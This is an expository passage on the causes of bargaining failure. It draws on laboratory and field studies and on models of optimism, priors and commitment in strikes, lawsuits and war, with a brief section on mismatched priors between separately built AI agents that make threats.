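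Forsythe and colleagues compared games that met this condition with games that did not, and found that it helped greatly to explain when strikes occurred. They also found that subjects differed greatly in altruism and in attitudes to risk. Bargaining models usually assume that players know each other's preferences, but these subjects could not have known them.

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended the design to six possible pies, from $1 to $6, all equally likely. Their 110 subjects, at Caltech and UCLA, each played 120 rounds with changing partners. Both players had ten seconds to move their offers along a scale with the mouse, in any order and as often as they liked. They made a deal if their positions matched for a second and a half.

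Theory predicts more strikes over small pies, whatever bargaining procedure the players use. Without the risk of a strike, an informed player with $6 could claim to have only $2, hand over $1 and keep $5. Frequent strikes over small pies deter this lie, because a player with $6 loses much more in a strike than one with $2.

The players therefore cannot have both equal splits and a deal every time. Camerer and colleagues worked out two compromises. In the "efficient" one, the players split pies of up to $4 equally, and the uninformed player gets $2 from any larger pie. In the "equal" one, every deal is an equal split, but strikes are more common.

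| Pie | Deals observed | Deals predicted, efficient | Deals predicted, equal | Uninformed player's average payoff from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 40% | 29% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 48% | 60% | 43% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 54% | 80% | 57% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 69% | 100% | 71% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 73% | 100% | 86% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, as predicted. But strikes destroyed 32 per cent of the available money, compared with 10 per cent in the efficient equilibrium and 24 per cent in the equal one. The subjects could have avoided all strikes if the uninformed player had always accepted the same small amount, such as 50 cents, but few people would consider that fair. When the pie was $5 or $6, the uninformed player most often got $2, and the next most common result was exactly half.

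More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model on 34 features, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since either player had moved. From about the third second, it could predict strikes roughly as well as someone who knew the size of the pie. A player who took a focal position, meaning half of one of the possible pies, was more likely to get a deal, unless the other player had chosen a different focal position.

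### Failures with nothing to hide

Laboratory bargainers can fail to agree even when neither side hides anything. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes* (Sopher, 1990), subjects bargained over a sum that shrank with each period of disagreement. Both players knew everything about the game, yet they often failed to agree, and the failures did not disappear with practice.

Alvin Roth and several colleagues had subjects divide points that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Suppose a point is worth four times as much to A as to B. If they split 100 points equally, A gets four times as much money. For them to get equal money, A must get 20 points and B 80. Nash's rule ignores the difference in what a point is worth to each player, because it changes only the scale of their gains.

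Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied which players knew what the points were worth to each player, to separate the effects of each player's knowledge. They found that these effects also depended on whether the information was common knowledge. This makes sense if fairness is part of the negotiation, since B can hardly ask for equal money without knowing what A's points are worth, and the request is less persuasive if A can pretend not to understand it.

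According to Camerer and colleagues, 10 to 20 per cent of the games in this series ended without agreement, although theory predicts that none should. Many did so because each player insisted on whichever standard, equal points or equal money, gave them more. These players may have been choosing a standard cynically, but people also seem to believe sincerely in the standard that suits them.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed the evidence for self-serving bias in bargaining in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In their experiments, students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same file, predicted what the judge would award, and then tried to settle. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle. When students knew their role before reading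 the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards.

A buyer who shades a bid, or a state that makes a low offer to an opponent who may be weak, loses some deals but gains on average, so the strategy is rational. The plaintiff who overestimates the award, however, gains nothing from the mistake and may turn down a settlement better than anything the court will give. The two sides also have the same information, so neither can resolve the dispute by revealing something.

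Better reasoning could therefore remove this cause of failure, but not the incentive to bluff. Babcock and Loewenstein report that students who had to list the weaknesses of their own case failed to settle 4 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who did not. Telling students about the bias did not have this effect, because they tended to assume it applied to the other side.

### Used cars

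Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations in the American wholesale market for used cars. Sellers, such as car dealers, banks and rental companies, first put each car up for auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below the minimum, the auction house passes offers back and forth between the seller and the highest bidder until they agree or one gives up.

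Larsen used the auction to estimate how much each side privately valued the car. Dealers' bids against each other show how much buyers value such cars. The auction price also serves as the first offer to the seller. A seller who accepts it must value the car at no more than that price, and a seller who walks away must value it at no less. Over many sales, these decisions put bounds on the distribution of sellers' reservation prices, without assuming which equilibrium the parties play.

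About 35 per cent of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that in about half to two-thirds of these failures, or 17 to 24 per cent of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The lost deals cost 12 to 23 per cent of the available surplus.

The best possible mechanism would lose a much smaller share of the surplus in this market than the 16 per cent it loses in the uniform example. Most sellers here value their cars at well below what buyers will pay, so the parties can be fairly sure that a gain exists. For cars that dealers sell, Larsen estimates that full efficiency would create a surplus of $2,442 to $5,045 per negotiation, and that the best mechanism would lose only $9 to $59 of it. The actual bargaining falls short of that mechanism by $377 to $1,123.

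Private information alone does not force the parties to lose this much. Larsen suggests that they may be playing one of the worse equilibria, or that alternating offers may be inefficient even at their best. The ideal mechanism may also be impractical, because everyone would have to know exactly how values are distributed and understand that honest reporting is in their interest. Larsen adds that all these problems would shrink or disappear if the parties had full information.

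Competition among buyers before the negotiation reduces the surplus lost. Larsen estimates that 39 to 45 per cent of the surplus would be lost if sellers had to bargain with a random buyer instead of the highest bidder.

### Haggling on eBay

On eBay, a seller who allows offers posts a price, and a buyer can either pay it or propose a lower one. They take turns, with up to three offers each and 48 hours to reply to each one. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) collected the offers on more than 25 million listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts for parties who know everything about each other. The rest ended in delayed agreement or no agreement.

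People like to propose and accept the midpoint between the last two offers. This is one of the strongest patterns, and neither kind of model explains it. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found the same preference in seven settings, including insurance claims, auto-rickshaw rides, house sales and a television game show. The midpoint is an obvious focal point, so the habit may help people to converge, but it also rewards whoever made the more extreme offer in the previous round.

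Freyberger and Larsen used 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products to estimate how often buyers and sellers fail to agree when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Negotiations over the most popular mobile phone in the sample ended in a deal 27.6 per cent of the time. Freyberger and Larsen estimate that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8 per cent of cases, so at least 46 per cent of the deals that could have benefited both sides failed. For the median product, the figure is at least 37 per cent.

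These estimates depend on an assumption about offers. Suppose two sellers both ask $300 for the same product. One buyer offers $200 and gets it, while another offers $290 and does not. Freyberger and Larsen assume that the second pair could also have gained from trading. The assumption is reasonable, but if we assume only that a gain was more likely in the second pair, the data are consistent with almost no inefficiency.

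The next table compares these results with the laboratory ones and with two more recent experiments that Freyberger and Larsen cite, by Bochet and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. The settings differ, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Setting | Good deals that failed | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no talk (Valley and colleagues) | 46% | assigned |
| Laboratory, with talk (Valley and colleagues) | 15% | assigned |
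| Laboratory (Bochet and colleagues) | 30% | assigned |
| Laboratory (Huang and colleagues) | 17% | assigned |
| Used-car trade (Larsen) | at least 21% | inferred from bids and replies |
| eBay, median product (Freyberger and Larsen) | at least 37% | inferred from offers |

### Strikes outside the laboratory

If unions use strikes to find out what firms can afford, or if firms use them to prove that they cannot afford much, longer strikes should end in lower wages. This is hard to see in strike data. In 1990, David Card tested the prediction on Canadian manufacturing contracts and found no systematic relation between wages and the length of strikes. The laboratory results are much clearer because Forsythe and colleagues and Camerer and colleagues knew how much there was to share. Card could not observe what each firm could have paid, and the same wage may be low for a prosperous firm but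 high for a struggling one.

The main rival theory, which needs no private information, is that the parties strike less when a strike would cost them more in total. Sopher's experiment gave this some support. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) list several field studies that strongly support it and several that do not, and argue that raising either side's costs can have ambiguous effects. Fearon's model of war suggests one way this could happen. A firm that would lose more from a strike is more willing to settle, but a union that knows this may demand more and take a greater risk of being refused.

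Strike counts also miss some of the delay. In the United States, union members can keep working under an expired contract while their union bargains, so a long dispute may never become a strike.

### Practice and skill

In the sealed-bid game, a buyer can raise their expected gain by bidding below their true value, even though this makes a deal less likely. When a novice with a value of 60 switches from an honest bid to the equilibrium bid, their expected gain rises by a third, but the chance of a deal falls from 52.5 to 35 per cent.

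Something similar may happen on eBay. Freyberger and Larsen split the buyers of each product by how many negotiations they had been in before. Among the more experienced half, at least 35.5 per cent of good deals failed, compared with at least 31.4 per cent among the rest. They suggest that experience may help buyers get better prices but also lead to more breakdowns. The evidence is only correlational, though, and both figures are lower bounds. They found no difference between experienced and inexperienced sellers.

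Practice had small effects in the ten-second game. Camerer and colleagues found that deals were about 3.5 percentage points more frequent in the second half of the session, and that uninformed players earned about 10 cents more from each one. Practice therefore came with both a larger total and a shift in shares toward uninformed players. Uninformed players did not benefit from opening with a high demand. Each extra dollar in their first demand was associated with a chance of a deal about 5 percentage points lower, and with only about 3 cents more when they reached one.

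The used-car traders are professionals who bargain all the time, and they still lose far more than private information makes unavoidable. But Freyberger and Larsen cite a later study of the same trade by Larsen and colleagues, in which skilled mediators substantially reduced the number of failed deals. A mediator, unlike a buyer or seller, has no reason to use that skill to move the price in one side's favour.

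## What happens when the two sides hold different beliefs?

The students who played plaintiff and defendant expected different awards because each was biased towards their own side. But two parties who read the same file and make no mistakes can still expect different awards if they held different beliefs before reading it.

### What the common prior does

Standard theory assumes that all parties start with the same prior, as in Harsanyi's framework, so their beliefs can differ only if they have seen different evidence. The standard models of shaded offers, screening and costly signals all make this assumption.

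Two parties can both maximise expected utility and still start from different priors. Expected utility theory requires a party's probabilities to be internally consistent, and Bayes' rule determines how the party revises them as evidence comes in, but neither determines the initial probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

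The mathematician Robert Aumann has defended the common prior assumption by arguing that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul objects that this argument needs an earlier stage at which the parties had not yet learned anything. If that stage is only a way to describe their current beliefs, he argues, then it is meaningless to say they agreed then. In *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, Eddie Dekel and Gul add that the reasons for assuming that everyone knows the model do not justify assuming a common prior as well.

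When there is plenty of evidence, the two sides' initial beliefs matter little. But bargaining power often depends on a single event, such as how a judge will rule in a particular case. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2010) gives the example of a plaintiff who knows exactly how often the judge sides with defendants but considers their own case unusual. The judge's past rulings don't show how unusual the case is.

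### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 is the best-known reason to expect beliefs to converge. The theorem implies that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant both start by giving the plaintiff a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each privately consults an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the experts' errors are independent. The plaintiff's expert predicts that the plaintiff will win and the defendant's expert predicts that the plaintiff will lose, so the plaintiff now puts the chance at 80 per cent and the defendant puts it at 20. If they honestly announce these figures, each can work out what the other's expert said. The two predictions cancel out, so both sides return to 50 per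 cent.

The proof starts from the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between A and B. A's probability for the event must be the same number, *a*, in all of them, because that probability is common knowledge. Given only that one of these situations holds, the probability A's prior assigns to the event is the average of A's probabilities over everything A might have seen, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, B's prior assigns the event B's number, *b*. If A and B have the same prior, *a* and *b* must be equal.

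If the two sides start with different priors, they may still disagree after sharing all their information. Suppose the defendant initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the plaintiff will win, while the plaintiff thinks it is 80 per cent. If they exchange everything their experts said and the evidence favours neither side on balance, their estimates will still be 20 and 80, even though each knows exactly what the other thinks and why.

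Even with a common prior, Aumann's agreement theorem applies only once both sides' probabilities are common knowledge, and bargainers have reason to prevent that. A plaintiff who gains by seeming confident can claim an 80 per cent chance of winning whatever the expert said. Aumann also recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, and that this could be evidence against a common prior.

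Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational parties should not hold on to a prior they got by chance. Suppose the plaintiff inherited a gene for optimism and the defendant one for pessimism. If both accept that this was chance, they must also accept that the case would have been just as strong if the genes had been swapped. Hanson's condition of pre-rationality requires a party's prior to match what the party would have believed before having any prior, if it had learned which priors nature would give everyone. Under this condition, the optimist and the pessimist must have the same prior unless each thinks its own came from a process that tracked the truth better.

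Hanson's argument is a good reason to distrust one's own optimism, but pre-rationality is a stronger requirement than ordinary consistency. A party that violates it can still have coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility. The parties may also sincerely disagree about where their priors came from, and then Hanson's argument does not require them to agree.

### Two optimists and one prize

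Suppose A and B can either divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it in a contest that costs each of them 0.1. Each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each knows the other thinks so. Each therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from the contest. No division gives both of them 0.6, so they fight.

In Fearon's model of war, there was always a range of settlements that both sides preferred to fighting, as wide as the total cost of war. Optimism narrows that range. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the chances that the parties give themselves, and *c*_A and *c*_B are their costs, no settlement satisfies both when

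*p*_A + *p*_B − 1 > *c*_A + *c*_B.

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. If each party put its chance at 60 per cent, an even split would just satisfy both. Yildiz gives the same condition for a lawsuit, with the costs measured as a share of the award.

Whether the contest counts as a breakdown depends on whose probabilities one uses. By their own beliefs, A and B lose nothing by fighting, because no settlement would give each of them as much as they expect to get from the contest. But an observer who applies a single probability of A winning, whatever its value, will calculate that the two can expect only 0.8 between them from fighting, and that some division would make both better off.

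Yasutora Watanabe used malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999 to estimate how optimistic real litigants are. According to Yildiz, who reviews this work, plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96 per cent on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30 per cent. The actual chance was about 50 per cent. Watanabe inferred these beliefs from the timing and terms of settlements, using a model in which optimism causes delay, so his estimates are less direct evidence than the students' predictions. Settlements took 1.7 years on average.

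Parties settle more often under final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, than under conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can choose any terms. Henry Farber and Max Bazerman argued that optimism alone cannot explain this difference.

### Waiting to be proved right

Parties can be optimistic about the bargaining itself, as well as about a contest whose winner an outsider decides. For example, each may expect to have the stronger position next month. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz modelled this with a version of Rubinstein's game in which chance decides who makes each offer. Making offers is valuable, and each party may expect to make more of them than the other thinks it will.

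Suppose two parties are dividing a dollar that loses 30 per cent of its value each round, and each is certain that it will make every future offer. If there are only two rounds, whoever makes the last offer takes everything, so each expects to get 70 cents in today's money by waiting. They can't both have 70 cents now, so they wait.

With four rounds, the same optimism leads to immediate agreement:

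- In the fourth round, whoever makes the offer takes everything. In the third, each therefore expects 70 cents on the dollar from waiting, and they do not agree.
- In the second round, each expects to get everything two rounds later, which is worth 49 cents on the dollar. The two claims add up to 98 cents, so a deal is possible. Whoever makes the offer gives the other 49 cents and keeps 51.
- In the first round, each expects to make that offer and keep 51 cents, worth about 36 cents now. The two claims add up to 71 cents, so they agree at once.

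Both parties are still optimistic, but about a smaller gain. Whoever makes the offer in the second round must satisfy an opponent who is just as optimistic about later rounds, so making that offer brings little gain. Yildiz proved that if the parties will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough, they reach agreement immediately. This result applies to optimism about the terms of future agreements. Parties who expect a court to rule in their favor can still prefer to wait for the ruling.

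A nearby deadline brings the delay back. Refusing the last offer destroys the whole surplus, so the right to make that offer is very valuable. Yildiz reports that optimistic parties may lose about half of the surplus by waiting for the deadline.

The two sides may also wait because each expects the other to change its mind. In Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), each side revises its estimate of how often A will make the offers by watching who makes them. Suppose A initially expects to make 80 per cent of the offers, B expects A to make 20 per cent, and each holds its belief about as firmly as if it had already watched ten rounds. A expects to make eight of the next ten offers, which would raise B's estimate to 50 per cent and lead B to accept terms that it would refuse today. B expects A to make only two, which would lower A's estimate to 50 per cent, so both are willing to wait.

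If each round of delay costs 1 per cent of the surplus, the two sides wait eleven rounds and then settle, having lost about a tenth of it. They know from the start when they will settle but not on what terms, so they can't agree on those terms at the outset. Their estimates are still 29 points apart when they settle. They stop waiting because the estimates now move so slowly that they expect to lose more than they gain from another round. Under private information, by contrast, delay is usually only a possibility, because some type would settle at once.

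In Yildiz's model, A and B may wait because each hopes that new evidence will change the other's mind, and they can lose up to about 17 per cent of the surplus by doing so. If they held the same beliefs as firmly as if they had watched a thousand rounds, neither could hope to change the other's mind soon, so they would settle immediately and avoid this loss.

Yildiz assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs. If they did not, he expects they would try to build a reputation for firm optimism, because a party gains from optimism in equilibrium. A plaintiff's confidence could then be sincere or a bluff, and the defendant would have to guess which.

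### Learning what the other side will do

The parties can disagree about each other's strategies as well as about outside events, but repeated dealings might correct their beliefs about strategies. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, has a belief about the other's strategy, and chooses the best reply to that belief. An earlier version of the paper states the main condition as a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. Under this condition, the players will eventually predict the course of play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

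A can learn B's actual strategy even if A initially gives it only a small probability. Suppose that probability is 1 per cent, and that the strategy predicts every move B makes, while the alternatives A considers give each of those moves a 50 per cent chance. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy, so after ten rounds A gives it a probability of 91 per cent. If A had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero however many rounds they played.

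The theorem does not require the players to share a common prior, so it is a strong argument that learning can replace one. But it does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, and that equilibrium may be a bad one. The players also need time to learn, and a merger or a border treaty may allow only one round of bargaining.

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. There are too many possible strategies for a player to give each one positive probability, and B's strategy depends on what B believes about A. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in a wide class of repeated games, if each player's beliefs let it learn to predict any strategy in some varied set, then at least one player has no best reply within the set its opponent can learn. A player who optimises therefore tends to use a strategy that its opponent cannot learn to predict.

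Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found a related obstacle when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose A and B repeatedly show one side of a coin each. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. If A expects heads, A will show heads. B can observe this and switch to tails, so A's prediction fails because A acted on it. Foster and Young proved that in some games this loop never ends, and perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other from their actions alone.

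Bargainers may still be able to learn to predict each other. In the coin game, one player's gain is the other's loss, but bargainers who both want a deal have some reason to be predictable. They also have a reason to hide the worst terms they would accept, and observing them helps least in predicting those terms.

### The threat that nobody tried

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict what will happen, but not necessarily what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. Suppose A and B renew a contract every year and split 100 units evenly. If A demanded 60, it would gain 10 if B gave in and lose 50 if B walked out for good, so the demand is worth making only if the chance of a walkout is below one in six. A believes the chance is 30 per cent, so it never makes the demand and never finds out how B would respond.

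After twenty years of even splits, A's estimate will still be 30 per cent, because A would have seen the same twenty years whether B would have given in to a demand for more or walked out. B may think that A has never asked for more because A considers an even split fair. Each predicts the other's behaviour correctly every year, so neither has reason to revise its explanation. If A's circumstances change and A demands more, A may treat a refusal as a bluff while B treats the demand as a betrayal.

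Better reasoning would not help A here, because A's evidence fits both possibilities equally well. A could find out by making the demand, but the harm a walkout would cause deters it. A would experiment more if less were at stake, so beliefs about rare and very damaging threats are likely to be the least tested. Torges makes the general point that observed behaviour does not settle which model of another agent is correct, so differences in belief may persist.

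### The prior selection problem

Developers who build AI agents separately may unintentionally give them different priors about other agents. Torges notes that a machine-learning system's prior could depend on the random numbers that set its initial weights, or on which other agents it encountered in training. Several priors may be equally reasonable, and individual rationality doesn't determine which one an agent should have. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and thinks it could do the most damage when agents make threats.

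Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target and says it will otherwise do 40 of damage. Some threateners have committed themselves to carrying this out, and others are bluffing. Because both kinds make the same threat, the target cannot tell from it which kind it faces. The target should pay if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 25 per cent, since a quarter of 40 is 10. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to pay.

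| Threatener's prior | Target's prior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | the threatener commits and the target pays |
| 10% | 10% | the threatener expects a refusal and does not commit |
| 40% | 10% | the threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threat is carried out |

In the last row, the threatener wrongly assumes the target shares its prior. The target expects to lose only 4 by refusing, a tenth of 40, so it refuses. The target then loses 40, and the threatener gets nothing and takes a loss from carrying out the threat. This does not happen when the two sides share a prior, whichever prior it is.

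A more careful threatener would allow that the target may have a different prior. If it would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, it should commit only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the target will pay. This makes a disaster less likely but does not rule it out, because the threatener's estimate of the target's prior may itself be untested.

One objection is that developers who can coordinate on their agents' priors could also tell the agents whom they will be dealing with, or avoid the problem by building a single agent. On this view, the difficulty is just that an agent does not know its partner, and discussing priors adds little. But developers who might be unable to settle every detail of how their agents form beliefs could still agree on a method for a few high-stakes situations, such as a standard for how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen. Averaging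 the probabilities the agents report would not work, because the target would gain by understating its own.

Even in this limited agreement, the choice of prior affects how much each side gets. In the example, the threatener gets 10 if the shared prior is 40 per cent and nothing if it is 10 per cent. Both developers would prefer either prior to a mismatch, but a developer who expects its agent to receive threats will want the lower one, and a developer who expects its agent to make them will want the higher one.

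## How can the power to commit, or the lack of it, prevent agreement?

Two parties who share a prior and hide nothing from each other can still fight because one of them cannot commit to keeping a deal that both want. Commitment can also prevent agreement when both parties bind themselves to incompatible demands and neither can back down.

### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

Fearon's second main explanation of war, after hidden resolve, requires no private information. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a settlement lasts only as long as both sides want to keep it.

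Suppose A and B share 100 units a year, forever. A unit next year is worth 0.9 units today, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. Each year A demands a share, and B accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and war costs each side 100. A would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but it is growing stronger, and from next year its chance would be 80 per cent. Both sides know all of this.

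If they fight now, B expects 60 per cent of 1,000, less the cost of 100, which is 500. A expects 300. A permanent split of 55 units a year for B and 45 for A would be worth 550 to B and 450 to A, so both prefer it to war. But next year B could expect only 100 from a war, equivalent to 10 units a year. A would then demand 90 units a year, and B would accept.

B can foresee this. The most A can offer B now is all 100 of this year's units, which, with 10 units a year afterwards, is worth 190 to B. B expects 500 from fighting, so it attacks. A would gladly promise B 55 units a year to prevent this, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise.

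Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. The rising side may therefore want to give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets in this way the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

The speed of the change matters. If A's chance of winning rose by 5 points a year for eight years, the two would stay at peace. A would leave B 95 units in the first year, 90 in the second and so on, and each payment would be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised this point to cases where the rising side does not make all the offers. If A can secure 700 next year by fighting, it cannot credibly leave B more than 300 from then on, which is worth 270 today. Adding this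 year's 100 gives B at most 370, still less than 500. In general, bargaining breaks down if

δ·*M*_A(next year) − *M*_A(this year) > *S* − [*M*_A(this year) + *M*_B(this year)],

where *M* is what a party can secure by fighting, *S* is the value of everything there is to share, and δ is the value today of a unit next year. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus from staying at peace. Here they are 330 and 200. Powell found the same condition at work in models of coups and long civil wars.

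#### How much this explains

German leaders in 1914 saw Russia's army growing and were willing to run a serious risk of war before it grew further. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and forced Austria to give way. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that fear of Russia's growing strength caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to gamble on that hope.

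Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon says both wanted to avoid.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, war costs each 10, and whichever side attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each can expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. If both attack at once, each expects only 40, so an even split would be better for both, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars, since he finds no leaders who reasoned this way even in July 1914. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable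 settlements and so make other problems worse.

Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of war both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell adds that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to states competing over advanced AI, and treats commitment problems as the more important source of a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

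### A prize that nobody can split

Some prizes, such as a throne claimed by two princes, cannot be divided, so every possible settlement may leave one side worse off than fighting would. Fearon accepted that this could in principle explain war but doubted its importance, because parties can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among families.

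Powell argued that indivisibility is another commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Each side expects 40 from fighting and 50 from a coin toss, so both prefer the toss. Once the coin lands, however, the loser would get nothing by honouring the result and still expects 40 from fighting. Both sides know this before they toss.

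Powell compares the toss to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. The toss would work if each side first deposited something worth more than 40 with a third party and would forfeit it by fighting. That requires a third party that both sides trust and neither can overpower.

### Winning more by giving up a choice

The power to bind oneself would solve these problems, but bargainers can also use it to claim a larger share. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1956) gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party against paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total,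 so the buyer can truthfully say that $16,000 is the limit, and the seller has to take it or leave it.

The bet has a weakness because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. A commitment works only if it is hard to undo. Schelling's more realistic examples include union leaders who stir up their members until the leaders cannot accept less than they demanded, and governments that negotiate under laws their legislature will not have time to change. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls continually seeing such ideas in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

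Schelling denied that intelligence or skill in debate is always an advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If two people there know each other's limits, the first to make a firm offer wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible. A party who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side cannot deter them with a commitment they never hear of.

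### Both sides lock in 60

Suppose A and B again play the demand game over 100 units, but each must lock in a demand of either 60 or 40. If both lock in 60, both get nothing.

| | B locks in 60 | B locks in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 0 each | A 60, B 40 |
| **A locks in 40** | A 40, B 60 | 40 each, 20 unclaimed |

Suppose A and B are dividing 100. Each must lock in a demand of 40 or 60, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Locking in 40 guarantees A 40. If A thinks B will lock in 60 with probability *q*, locking in 60 brings A 60(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 40 if *q* is below one third. If each party thinks the other will lock in 60 with a probability of 25 per cent, each expects 45 from locking in 60, so both do it and both get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and a more intelligent party with the same estimate would make the same choice.

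Bargaining can break down even when both parties' estimates are correct. In the equilibrium where both parties behave alike, each locks in 60 one third of the time, so the deal breaks down one time in nine. Each gets 40 on average, the same as it would get by locking in 40 every time. In two other equilibria, one party always locks in 60 and the other 40, but the parties would have to agree on who gets the 60. They could avoid the clash if their commitments could depend on each other, but here each party has to commit without knowing the other's choice.

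#### When backing down is possible but costly

Real commitments are rarely absolute. A union leader who retreats loses face, and a government that breaks a public pledge may lose votes. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each side decides what to demand, and if the demands clash, each chooses whether to back down. Backing down hurts the side that does it, and each side learns only how much it would lose itself.

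Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and backing down costs each of them nothing with probability 90 per cent and 50 units with probability 10 per cent. If both have demanded 60 and only one backs down, it gets 40, less its cost. If both back down, they split the 100 evenly before costs. A party with the high cost never backs down. In one equilibrium, a party with no cost also stands firm one time in nine, hoping that the other will back down. Each party therefore stands firm 20 per cent of the time overall, and the deal fails 4 per cent of the time. Both still demand 60 because each expects to get 48 on average, compared with the 40 it would get by demanding only 40.

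A party may be drawn to an aggressive demand because the other party might back down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that if a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium of his model carries some risk of disagreement. Dutta studied what changes if these costs become public after the parties have made incompatible demands.

Greedier demands make agreement harder. If one party demands 95 out of 100, the other gets only 5 by giving in, so even a small penalty for backing down is enough to make it stand firm.

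### Pretending to be stubborn

A party may benefit from seeming committed even if it is not. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) added to Rubinstein's bargaining game a few stubborn parties that always demand the same share and never accept less. Ordinary parties want the best deal they can get, and nobody can directly observe which type a party is.

Suppose A and B both demand 60 out of 100, each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, and each day of delay takes 1 per cent off the value of a deal. An ordinary party that gives in gets 40, so it loses 0.4 by waiting a day. If the other side gives in instead, it gains 20. So waiting is just worthwhile if the other side has a 2 per cent chance of giving in that day.

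In equilibrium, each side gives in at that rate. As the days pass, each becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn, and after about 230 days only stubborn parties are still holding out. On average, the pair waits about 25 days and loses more than 20 of the 100 units to the delay. An ordinary party gets 40 on average, the same as if it had given in at once. Only one pair in 10,000 consists of two stubborn parties, who never agree, so nearly all of the loss comes from ordinary parties imitating stubborn ones.

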